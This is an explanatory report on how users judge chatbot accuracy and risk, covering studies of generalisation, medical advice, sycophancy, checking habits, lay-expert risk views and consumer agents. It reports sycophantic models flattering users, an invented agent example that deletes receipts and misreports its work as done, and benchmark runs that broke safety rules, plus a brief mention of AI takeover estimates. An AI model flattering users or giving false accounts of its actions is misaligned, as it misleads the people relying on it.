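The harm from overestimating a system's accuracy depends on the stakes. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses a simple rule for when to hand over a task. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system is worth using only when the chance of a right answer is at least α/(1 + α). Suppose a user wants to have her receipts sorted, and a wrongly sorted batch causes four times the trouble that a correct one saves. The threshold is then 80%. If she believes the system is right 90% of the time, she hands the receipts over, expecting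 to save 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 units of trouble per batch. If the true rate is 70%, she would have sorted them herself had she known, because using the system adds an average of 0.5 units of trouble per batch (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5).

### How people generalise

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of people using a language model's answer to one question to judge whether it would answer another correctly. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

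For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so they don't treat every success as a sign of general ability. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would change their estimates. It predicted that a correct answer about a television sitcom wouldn't change how good people think a model is at arithmetic. The average predicted chance that someone would revise an estimate was higher after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

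Some of the inferences were wrong in the same way as in the lease example. People who saw the model Llama 2 answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. It also correctly tracked one football player through a series of position swaps, then failed on an almost identical question about another player.

The researchers then compared eight models by how well people's predicted beliefs matched what each model could do. GPT-4 ranked first (0.57) when right and wrong answers counted equally, but last when errors counted so heavily that users should demand 99% confidence. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when the stakes are high. But the eight high-stakes scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and they were based on the small model's predictions of people's beliefs rather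 than people's own estimates. The results support the idea that a better system can be harder to use safely, but they give little indication of how large the problem is.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested more directly whether people expect a chatbot to find the same things hard as humans do. On 414 mathematics questions from international school tests, ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, and the study's human test-takers averaged 67%. ChatGPT was about as reliable on questions people found hard as on those they found easy. Participants expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest. They therefore trusted it too much on the easy questions and too little on the hard ones.

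Participants also raised their estimates more after seeing ChatGPT succeed on a hard question than on an easy one, as the lease example assumes. But the example goes further than the experiment, in which the researchers asked for revised estimates only on hard questions because people were already close to certain that ChatGPT could do the easy ones. So users may become overconfident about simple tasks without first seeing an impressive success.

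Experience does not necessarily correct the mistake. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people chose 60 times whether to give a task to a human or an AI, and saw the result each time. Humans were better at one type of task (78% to 66%) and the AI was much better at the other (66% to 23%), so the best policy was to give each type to whichever did it better. At the end, 34% of participants gave the AI both types when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box".

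A human-like manner made a difference in this experiment, apparently by changing what people expected the system to be good at. It had made no difference in most of the earlier experiments that measured decisions. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the result needs repeating.

The same habit can make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real failures by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and child-rearing. All the answers were useless, but only some were mistakes a person might make. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install one is an understandable misreading, while an answer about brands of baby food is bizarre. Of the parents who saw the stranger failures, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more humanlike ones. A bizarre answer would be a good reason to avoid a human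 adviser, but it was a poor reason to avoid Dewey, which was highly accurate overall.

People seem to project human preferences, as well as human abilities, onto AI systems. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment in which people predicted what GPT-4o would choose when it made decisions on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were closer to what other people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

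The failures in these studies come from models that are now several generations old. Performance is still uneven, according to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), which describes how a system can answer one question correctly and then give a plausible, confident, but wrong answer to another that looks much the same. Users can't tell in advance which questions the system will get wrong. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people's intuitions about how an AI system will generalise from task to task are badly wrong, because the system lacks some of the mental processes behind human performance. If so, people's inferences will improve only as they learn what a particular system does well and badly, which can change with the next version.

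### Medical advice

Unlike someone given ready-made quiz questions, a real user has to decide what to tell the chatbot as well as what to believe. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied both decisions in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical situations, such as a student who suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had influenced their choice. Doctors wrote the scenarios and determined the correct answers.

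The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Given the full text of a scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 95% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in at most 44.2%. The control group named relevant conditions more often than the participants using models, and chose the right action about as often.

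The transcripts show that some of the models' medical knowledge never reached the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were tested without users. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important details, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. A doctor would have asked about the missing details, but these chatbots often answered using only what the user had told them.

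The second loss happened when users chose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants' final lists averaged 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant. Picking from the suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so participants' judgement improved the list only slightly. Steyvers and colleagues found something similar with quiz questions. Part of the fall in success came from listing fewer conditions, since one relevant condition was enough to score, but that doesn't affect these percentages.

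Two participants cited the chatbot's human qualities to explain their choice, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another used a much better method, holding back some information and then using it to test the conditions the chatbot suggested. How confident a chatbot seemed was a poor guide, because similar questions could get very different answers. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in almost the same words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

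The participants were not ill, so they may have been calmer or less careful than someone with a real headache. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and later models have more medical knowledge. However, lack of knowledge was not the main problem here, since the models named a relevant condition in nearly every case when tested alone. A chatbot that asks about missing symptoms and puts the most dangerous possibility first could help more than one that scores higher on medical exams. Testing such a chatbot would require real users, because when Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients, the results barely predicted how people did.

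### Agreement and flattery

Users also judge an answer by whether it agrees with them. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When posters on a Reddit forum asked whether they had behaved badly and the community decided that they had, the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time.

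The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from that forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

After one conversation, people who got the supportive replies were more convinced that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and by 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively.

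Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the system more. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that in an experiment with imagined conflicts, sycophancy raised trust in the system's performance by 0.46 points from a baseline of about 4.7, and trust in its morals by 0.59 points from about 4.4. These increases were modest, but they came from replies that the forum's readers would have called wrong.

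The experiments show that agreement increases trust more clearly than they show that users trusted bad advice. A forum's verdict is a judgement rather than a fact like a drug interaction, and nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts. Users can reasonably take agreement from an independent adviser as a good sign, but it means much less from a system that supports most people who ask. A user who talks to only one chatbot about her own quarrels has no way to notice that it supports most people.

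The effect on people's judgement was about the same whether the chatbot's replies were warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and whether they were labelled as coming from a person or an AI. It was stronger among people who considered the adviser objective. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a neutral database may therefore be easier to flatter than someone who thinks of it as a salesman, although the experiments didn't measure these mental models.

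### What people say about checking

Users don't have to rely on such cues if they check the answer. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, the survey in which 70% of Americans said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, also asked an open-ended question about whether people check the results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they did at least sometimes, including 13% who said "always".

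About a quarter of the 890 respondents described comparing the answer with other sources, usually through a search engine. Another 11% checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Those who didn't check said they used AI only for unimportant things, that checking defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time, or that they trusted the AI. One respondent trusted it because it "has access to the entire internet", which is a version of the lookup theory.

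People report much less checking when a survey asks about specific information. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online workers about where they looked for health information. Of the 63 who had used a chatbot for it, 12 (19%) had cross-checked what it told them and 30 had followed the advice. With so few chatbot users, the true share who cross-check could plausibly be from 11% to 30%, still far below 75%.

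Both figures can be right, because "at least sometimes" includes people who check one answer in ten. If three-quarters of users each checked a quarter of their answers, about 19% of all answers would get checked. People answering the general question may also describe how they would like to use AI rather than how they do, and the two surveys sampled different groups.

Just over half of the 63 had not followed the advice, so the low figure also doesn't prove that people accepted bad medical advice. The rates of checking and following were both lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. Some people may not check because they have already decided not to act on the answer. The worrying group is those who acted without checking. These totals put its size somewhere between 18 of the 63, if everyone who checked also followed the advice, and 30.

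Both surveys rely on what people remember and choose to report. People who say they check answers may also check them badly, for instance by confirming that a link exists without opening it. Logs of what people do after they receive an answer would be better evidence.

### Why rarer errors may weaken checking

As chatbots improve, each check becomes less likely to find a mistake. Suppose that checking an answer takes two minutes and that catching a mistake saves twenty. If one answer in five is wrong, a check saves four minutes on average, which is more than it takes. If one in twenty is wrong, it saves only one minute on average. A user can then sensibly stop checking, except when a mistake would do far more harm than the loss of twenty minutes.

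A run of good answers makes it harder to tell how reliable the system is. If a system gets one answer in five wrong, the chance of 20 right answers in a row is about 1%. That chance rises to 36% with one error in twenty answers and 82% with one in a hundred. Many users of a fairly reliable chatbot will therefore have no recent experience of it being wrong. Errors they don't notice add to the impression of reliability because they feel the same as right answers. Once users stop checking, they stop collecting evidence that could change their minds.

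In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), some respondents said they checked results at first and then came to trust them. The researchers warn that people's inclination to check may change as mistakes become fewer or subtler, and that those who check only suspicious answers will miss errors that look normal. These are recollections and a warning rather than a test, and some respondents may have come to trust their chatbot because it was reliable for what they asked.

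Less checking also doesn't necessarily lead to more harm. If accuracy rises to 95%, a user who once accepted 14 wrong answers in 100 can accept every answer unread and get only five wrong ones. She is better off unless those five include the answers that matter most, such as the one about her tablets. She can rarely tell that an answer is wrong from the way it reads, so she needs to choose which answers to check by how much a mistake would harm her.

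## How lay users and experts judge the risks of AI

A user who wants to check only the answers that could harm her has to judge roughly how likely each one is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. She seldom has figures for either, so she has to rely on something else.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and liking

From the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate the risks of dozens of activities and technologies, and looked for what the riskiest-seeming ones had in common. Dread explained much of the difference in ratings. A hazard seemed riskier if it could kill many people at once, if people felt unable to control it, or if some people bore the danger while others got the benefit. People were also warier of unfamiliar hazards, meaning those that were new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their effects.

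In one of these surveys, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts on risk ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays higher than the League members did, at 7th rather than 22nd. The experts' rankings followed yearly deaths fairly closely, while lay people gave more weight to other things, such as the chance of a catastrophe.

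AI in general has many of the features that make a hazard seem risky. It is new, hard to understand and hard to avoid. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that 59% of American adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI played a part in their lives. A chatbot on a user's phone has few of these features. The user chose to open it, can close it, and may have used it many times without harm. Slovic's work therefore suggests that the same person could consider AI very risky and their chatbot hardly risky.

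People also judge risk by how they feel about a thing, which Slovic and his colleagues called the affect heuristic. If they like a technology, they tend to think its benefits are large and its risks small. In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and others told people that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits. People then tended to rate its risks lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. Similarly, a user who enjoys talking to a chatbot may think it less likely to leak her messages, though her enjoyment is not evidence about its security.

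### What the public and AI experts expect

McClain and colleagues at Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions between August and October 2024. The experts were far more hopeful about AI overall, but the two groups differed much less on some specific harms.

| | Public | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
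| Expect a negative effect | 35% | 15% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally more than harm them | 24% | 76% |
| Very or extremely concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Very or extremely concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Very or extremely concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Expect a negative effect on elections | 50% | 61% |

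The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024 who lived in the United States and confirmed that their work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so an "expert" could be someone who studies hiring law and has never trained a model. The researchers did not weight the answers, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so the percentages describe only the people who replied.

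The experts' 56% and the public's 17% are both forecasts, so the gap between them does not measure public error. Slovic's experts could consult figures for deaths from X-rays or motorcycles, but nobody has such figures for the next 20 years of AI. Someone who builds language models knows more than most people about what the models can do, but may know no more about elections or labour markets.

Pew Research Center surveyed the public again in February 2026, polling 5,119 adults. Of these, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% expected a negative one. Most (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly, while 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. Most (71%) also expected AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expected it to make their information more secure.

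There is no good evidence that people became less hopeful between the two surveys. The published positive total fell from 17% to 16% only because of rounding, since 4% answered "very positive" and 12% "somewhat positive" both times. The negative share rose from 35% to 40%, which is more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. But the question had changed from asking about the effect on "the U.S." to the effect on "society", and some people may expect AI to help their own country while harming the world.

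The wording of the question about chatbots also changed. In 2024, 33% of adults said they had *ever used* one, and in 2026, 49% said they *ever use* one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could answer yes to the older question and no to the newer one, so use probably grew by more than these figures show.

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found a similar gap among mostly European respondents, though both groups were more pessimistic. They compared 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry with 212 members of the public. Looking about ten years ahead, 33% of practitioners viewed AI's effect on society favourably and 51% unfavourably, compared with 10% and 77% of the public. When asked which areas of life, from healthcare to entertainment, AI benefits overall, 21% of practitioners and 56% of the public chose none.

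The researchers recruited participants through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people swap surveys, so their percentages are a poor guide to public opinion in Europe. Still, in two quite different samples, people who work on AI were more hopeful about it than people who don't, though the samples differed on whether they were hopeful on the whole.

### Which risks people expect from chatbots

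Polls about AI in general reveal little about what people expect from a chatbot in daily use. In *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked 123 Americans to rate how likely a chatbot was to produce various kinds of harmful output, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Nearly all participants had used a chatbot. The median rating was 3 for unhelpful or false output, 2 for stereotypes and other discriminatory output, and 1.5 for offensive or threatening language.

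This order seems sensible, since companies train their chatbots to avoid abuse, and abuse is easy to recognise, whereas a false statement can look just like a true one. But the category rated most likely combined false information with being less helpful in some dialects or to some social groups, so its rating of 3 doesn't show how often people expect a wrong answer. The survey also asked only about likelihood. A participant could think dangerous medical advice very unlikely and still consider it the worst thing a chatbot might produce. The researchers deliberately left out large-scale harms such as job losses, which a user can't observe in a chatbot's replies.

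Some of the answers seem to reflect the affect heuristic. Participants who considered chatbots polite tended to think false or unhelpful output less likely, with a correlation of −0.37. Politeness has little to do with accuracy, so a general liking for chatbots may have influenced both ratings. But a few bad experiences could also have influenced both, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations.

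Trust and perceived risk did not always go together. The researchers sorted participants into three groups, two of which trusted chatbots about equally but differed in how likely they thought harmful output was. People in the more cautious group seem to have accepted that a chatbot could go wrong without concluding that they shouldn't trust it. This is reasonable if they can catch the mistakes or the mistakes do little damage.

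A human-like manner could also lower perceived risk by making users feel well looked after. Reani, He and Bao (2026) tested this in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* with 1,256 people, most of them American, who asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had a human photograph or a picture of a computer, the name David or a bot number, and a friendly or machine-like writing style. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the eight combinations. Participants then read a recommendation and rated the risk of following it from 1 to 7.

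The friendly writing made the adviser seem more human by 0.29 points out of 7. The photograph added about 0.2 points, a borderline result, and the name made no difference. None of the three had a significant effect on trust. This agrees with most of the earlier experiments, in which human-like features affected how people saw a chatbot more than how they behaved.

The paper's conclusion that anthropomorphism lowers perceived risk rests on correlations among participants' own ratings. People who saw the adviser as more human also considered it more competent and reliable, and people who considered it competent saw less risk in its advice. Among participants who knew little about investing, each extra point of human-likeness was associated, through perceived competence, with 0.09 points less perceived risk. Among those who said they knew a lot, the reduction was 0.06 points, but human-likeness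 was also separately associated with 0.16 points more perceived risk. Overall, knowledgeable people who found the adviser human-like therefore tended to see slightly more risk.

Participants who felt that the adviser was warm and cared about them rated the risk about the same as others did, or slightly higher. This counts against simply applying the affect heuristic to chatbots, although feeling warmly towards an adviser is different from feeling good about an investment. The abstract states that both kinds of trust reduced perceived risk, but the results support this only for trust in the adviser's competence.

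These associations are all small. The full statistical model, which also included age, education and income, explained about 7% of the variation in perceived risk. Participants had no savings at stake. The experiment also didn't establish how risky the advice was, so it can't show whether the people who saw less risk were wrong.

### Distrusting AI and using it every day

Many people who expect harm from AI use chatbots anyway. In the 2026 survey, 71% of adults expect AI to make their personal information less secure and 49% use chatbots, so at least 20% of adults (71 + 49 − 100) are in both groups. That is at least two in five chatbot users, and the true share is probably higher.

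These views may be consistent, because people answer differently about society and about themselves. In the same survey, 23% expected AI to affect them personally in a positive way and 31% in a negative way, while for society the figures were 16% and 40%. Some of this gap may be ordinary optimism about one's own life, but a risk can also be small for each person and large for a country.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance each year that a breach at a chatbot company will expose her conversations and cause her £500 worth of trouble. That is an average cost of £5 a year, which she might gladly accept for a tool that saves her an hour a month. But if one breach would expose all ten million account holders, there is a 1% chance each year of £5 billion in damage. She can sensibly keep her account and still want a regulator to inspect the company.

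Giving up the chatbot would also do nothing about many of the harms that worry her. If she fears that AI will put journalists out of work or fill the news with fabrications, she would lose the convenience of asking ChatGPT for recipes without making either outcome less likely.

Convenience can outweigh even risks to users themselves. In Tolsdorf and colleagues' most sceptical group, which trusted chatbots least and rated harmful output as most likely, 41% used them more than once a week. That is only about 15 people, but the researchers also cite a study in which users disclosed sensitive health information to language models because it was quick and easy, despite worrying about privacy. Users benefit immediately, while any harm from the disclosure may come years later or never.

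People can also distrust a company and still find its product useful. Pew Research Center found that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, yet 61% of chatbot users said that chatbots helped their productivity. Users can judge a summary by reading it, but they can't see what the company does with the document they uploaded. In a survey of 267 American users, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen found moderate concern about how companies handle data but low awareness of the companies' privacy policies.

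People's views of AI in general can therefore differ from their views of a particular system, and neither predicts the other well. People who tell a pollster that they distrust AI may not check what a chatbot tells them about their medication. People who say they find their chatbot useful may still support strict AI laws.

### Does the public worry because it knows too little?

The public knows less about AI than experts do and worries more about it. An obvious explanation is that people worry because they know less, so better information would calm them. Critics of this way of thinking about science and the public call it the deficit model. Loakman and Lin partly adopt it when they conclude from their results that the public needs to be better informed, though they also urge practitioners to listen more to people outside the industry.

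Lay users have a lot to learn about how chatbots work, since nearly half of Americans think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. In Tolsdorf and colleagues' survey, frequent users saw less risk in chatbots. But they may have been less worried before they started using them, and using a chatbot teaches people little about how it works.

Americans became more concerned about AI as it became more familiar, although concern should have fallen if ignorance caused it. The share who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 40% in August 2024. McClain and colleagues report that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 51% over the same period. However, hearing about AI is a poor measure of understanding it, and much of what people heard may have been alarming. Differences by age also count against the deficit model. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried,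 Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that adults under 30 stand out for how much they use AI, yet are more likely than older people to expect it to harm both society and themselves.

About 30% of Loakman and Lin's public respondents worked in technology outside AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the rest. A general technical background evidently did not make these respondents much more optimistic, though with only about 64 of them, the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

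The deficit model explains the pattern of worries even less well. The public was much more concerned than experts about jobs and human contact, equally concerned about bias, and slightly less concerned about false information, whereas general ignorance should make people more afraid of most things AI might do. In one case, experts' beliefs would give people more to worry about. Only 33% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts, who were also much more likely to think AI already drives better than people do.

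Differences in values explain some of the gap between lay users and experts better than differences in technical understanding do. Loakman and Lin asked whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available material without explicit consent. The public opposed it by 90% to 4%, and practitioners by 64% to 31%. Explaining how training works would show people what companies do with their writing, but it wouldn't settle whether companies ought to ask first. Someone who thinks a friendly chatbot is a poor substitute for a neighbour is also making a value judgement rather than a technical mistake.

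**Exposure to harm** is another likely cause. An AI researcher may earn more as the technology spreads, while a translator or a cashier may lose work. Three-quarters of experts expected to benefit personally, which probably affects their view of AI's future. People with different prospects can reasonably differ in how much the same facts worry them. Self-interest may also distort experts' judgement, as inexperience may distort the public's.

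The effect of **distrust of institutions** is clearest when the people in charge change. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 54% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under a Republican president, Gottfried and colleagues found that the share had risen to 74% among Democrats and fallen to 61% among Republicans. Democrats are unlikely to have lost knowledge about AI in those eighteen months, so lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the rise. These answers concern government rather than the danger of AI itself, but people who doubt that anyone will control a risk have good reason to rate it higher.

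Research on older controversies has produced similar findings. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed sheep farmers in north-west England, where fallout had led the government to restrict sales of their animals. Officials first said the restrictions would last three weeks, then extended them indefinitely. The farmers distrusted later assurances because they had seen scientists make confident mistakes and ignore what farmers knew about grazing on the hills. In a 2012 study of climate change, Dan Kahan and colleagues found that Americans with more scientific knowledge and better numeracy were no more worried overall than those with less, and were more sharply divided along cultural lines.

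Knowledge may still matter. The most direct test of the deficit model would be to test what people know, teach them more and then measure their concern again, but none of the AI surveys did this. Correcting the belief that chatbots use a database might well change which answers a user checks, but it seems much less likely to change her views on consent or whether she trusts the government.

### Experts disagree too

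Experts' views in these surveys differed widely by gender and employer. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts surveyed were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

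Some specialists take the possibility of a catastrophe seriously. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, wrote in 2023 that he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. One of his concerns is that training rewards AI systems for results that are easy to measure, which may not be what people want.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are much less alarmed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades because people and organisations take time to change how they work. They doubt that AI will escape human control, and would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build powerful systems.

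These specialists all know far more about AI than a typical chatbot user, so their disagreement can't come from the kind of ignorance that, under the deficit model, causes public worry. They differ about how quickly capable systems will change the world and how well people will keep control of them, so a lay person who wanted to defer to experts would first have to choose among them.

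## How the risk changes when a chatbot can take actions

Most studies of trust in chatbots used products that could only reply to users. By autumn 2026, millions of people had a chatbot that could also send email, shop and sign in to websites for them.

### Agents for the public

OpenAI launched Dots, agents that work inside ChatGPT, in September 2026. At first users needed a $100-a-month subscription, but since 2 December a $20 one has been enough. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They can also sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

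Meta's agent, Muse, orders groceries and calls customer service lines (ABC News, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about a quarter of the people who created a Muse use it daily and that connecting it to email or calendars is popular, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported. He also said that more than a quarter of the engaged users who shop through Muse spend over $200 per purchase on average.

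The connected accounts are better evidence that users rely on Muse than that they trust its security, although Zuckerberg took them as a sign of trust. People may connect their email because it is convenient, even if they doubt the security, just as some users tell chatbots about their health while worrying about privacy. The figures also can't show whether Muse's security deserves trust.

Agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can act without a new prompt and keep working when the user is away. People who know only chatbots may assume that nothing happens until they press enter and that everything stops when they close the window. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a Dot with a standing assignment to watch someone's internet bill, which keeps working after she closes the app. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people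 in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's policy, and starts a refund request once she approves. Internal Meta data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* show over 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week, and over 4 million using it in some way. The difference may include people who only read what Muse had found or done without being asked.

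Americans almost never name agents as the first kind of AI in Pew Research Center's polling, so most new users of agents probably bring expectations from chatbots.

### One task, step by step

Suppose the user with the crowded inbox types "delete the old newsletters". An agent might handle this invented request as follows:

| Step | What happens | What she sees | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
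| Request | The product combines her sentence with its standing instructions, its notes about her and a list of tools | Her own sentence | The rest of the context |
| Plan | The model generates a plan | "I'll look for newsletters over a year old" | How it will tell newsletters from other mail |
| Tool call | The model generates a search for messages over a year old that contain "unsubscribe", and the software runs it | "Searching your mail" | The search term |
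| Result read back | The software adds the senders and subject lines of 2,300 messages to the context | A count, or nothing | The list, which includes 40 receipts |
| Next action | The model generates a command to delete all 2,300, and the software runs it | "Done! I deleted 2,300 old newsletters" | The deletion of the receipts |

The search matched the receipts because shops often put an "unsubscribe" link at the bottom. Some products show more of the chatbot's steps than others, but even a user who could see the search term might not realise that it would match receipts.

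For a longer task, the product repeats the last three steps until the model's output indicates that the work is finished.

When a chatbot answers a question, the user can read everything it produced. Here she reads only a summary, and the work itself is in her mailbox. The summary is also generated text, so it can be wrong in the same ways as any other answer. The final message in the example is false, but it is worded just as it would be if it were true.

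### Wrong answers and wrong actions

When a chatbot can take actions, its mistakes can do harm without the user doing anything. If a chatbot that only answers questions wrongly tells a user that she can delete her receipts, she still has them unless she deletes them. If an agent makes the same mistake and deletes them itself, she loses them unless someone steps in.

Ignoring a chatbot's output therefore protects a user from mistaken answers but exposes her to mistaken actions. Suppose a system makes ten mistakes, and the user looks at only half of its output and catches 30% of the mistakes she looks at. If the mistakes are answers, the five she ignores have no effect, and she accepts an average of 3.5 of the other five. If they are actions that take effect at once, the five she ignores also cause harm, which raises the average to 8.5 even though the system is just as accurate and she is just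 as careful.

The same difference makes agents useful. If the system also gets 90 things right, she can benefit from all 90 if they are actions, but only from the 45 she looks at if they are answers. Someone who never delegates avoids the harm but loses this benefit.

The contrast between answers and actions has exceptions. A wrong answer can do harm by persuading someone to do nothing. In Bean and colleagues' study, for example, one participant described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage and the chatbot advised lying down in a dark room. And when an agent has to ask before it acts, its proposal is more like an answer, because nothing happens until the user accepts it, though she may do so without reading it.

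Years of chatting can leave a user badly prepared for a chatbot that takes actions. She may have seen hundreds of mistakes that did her no harm, because she ignored them or asked again. She could reasonably conclude that a chatbot's mistakes do little harm, and she would be right about most of its answers.

### Small errors over many steps

Agents also have more chances to go wrong within a single request. If a task has 20 steps, each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A user who ran such a task every week could expect an error in nine or ten runs a year.

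The chance of at least one error changes quickly with the reliability of each step and the length of the task:

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

Real errors are rarely independent. If the agent misinterprets "newsletter" in its plan, every later step may go wrong for the same reason. With 20 steps that each fail 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error could range from 1%, if the errors always occurred together, to 20%, if they never did. When errors cluster, fewer tasks go wrong, but the damage in each is greater. An agent can also recover from an error, for instance by trying a different search when the first finds nothing.

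Testing agents on whole tasks avoids these assumptions. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks based on more than 10 million user requests, with messy files and conflicting sources. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts. If each step independently succeeded 99% of the time, a task of about 47 steps would have the same pass rate. The pass rate doesn't show how reliable each step is, though, because an agent can also fail a short task by misunderstanding the request.

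Agents have improved quickly on everyday tasks. On OpenAI's *LifeVal*, a benchmark of 169 tasks such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork, GPT-5.2 scored 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra 80.6%, according to a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026). GPT-6 Astra's very different scores on the two benchmarks show how much a score depends on which tasks are chosen and how they are marked. A user can't tell from either score how often an agent will succeed with her own inbox.

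An agent can also complete a task correctly but unsafely. ShellBench graded runs for both correctness and safety. Of its 53,100 runs, 26,151 met the correctness requirements, but 2,589 of those (about one in ten) had a safety failure, according to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026). A user who checked only whether the agent had finished the job would have missed these failures.

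### Undoing the damage

How much harm a wrong action does depends on whether the user can reverse it, and even a reversible action can become permanent if nobody notices it in time. Many mail programs keep deleted messages in a bin for about a month. If a chatbot deletes a receipt by mistake, the user can restore it in a few seconds the next day, but not if she first looks for it months later, when she files her tax return.

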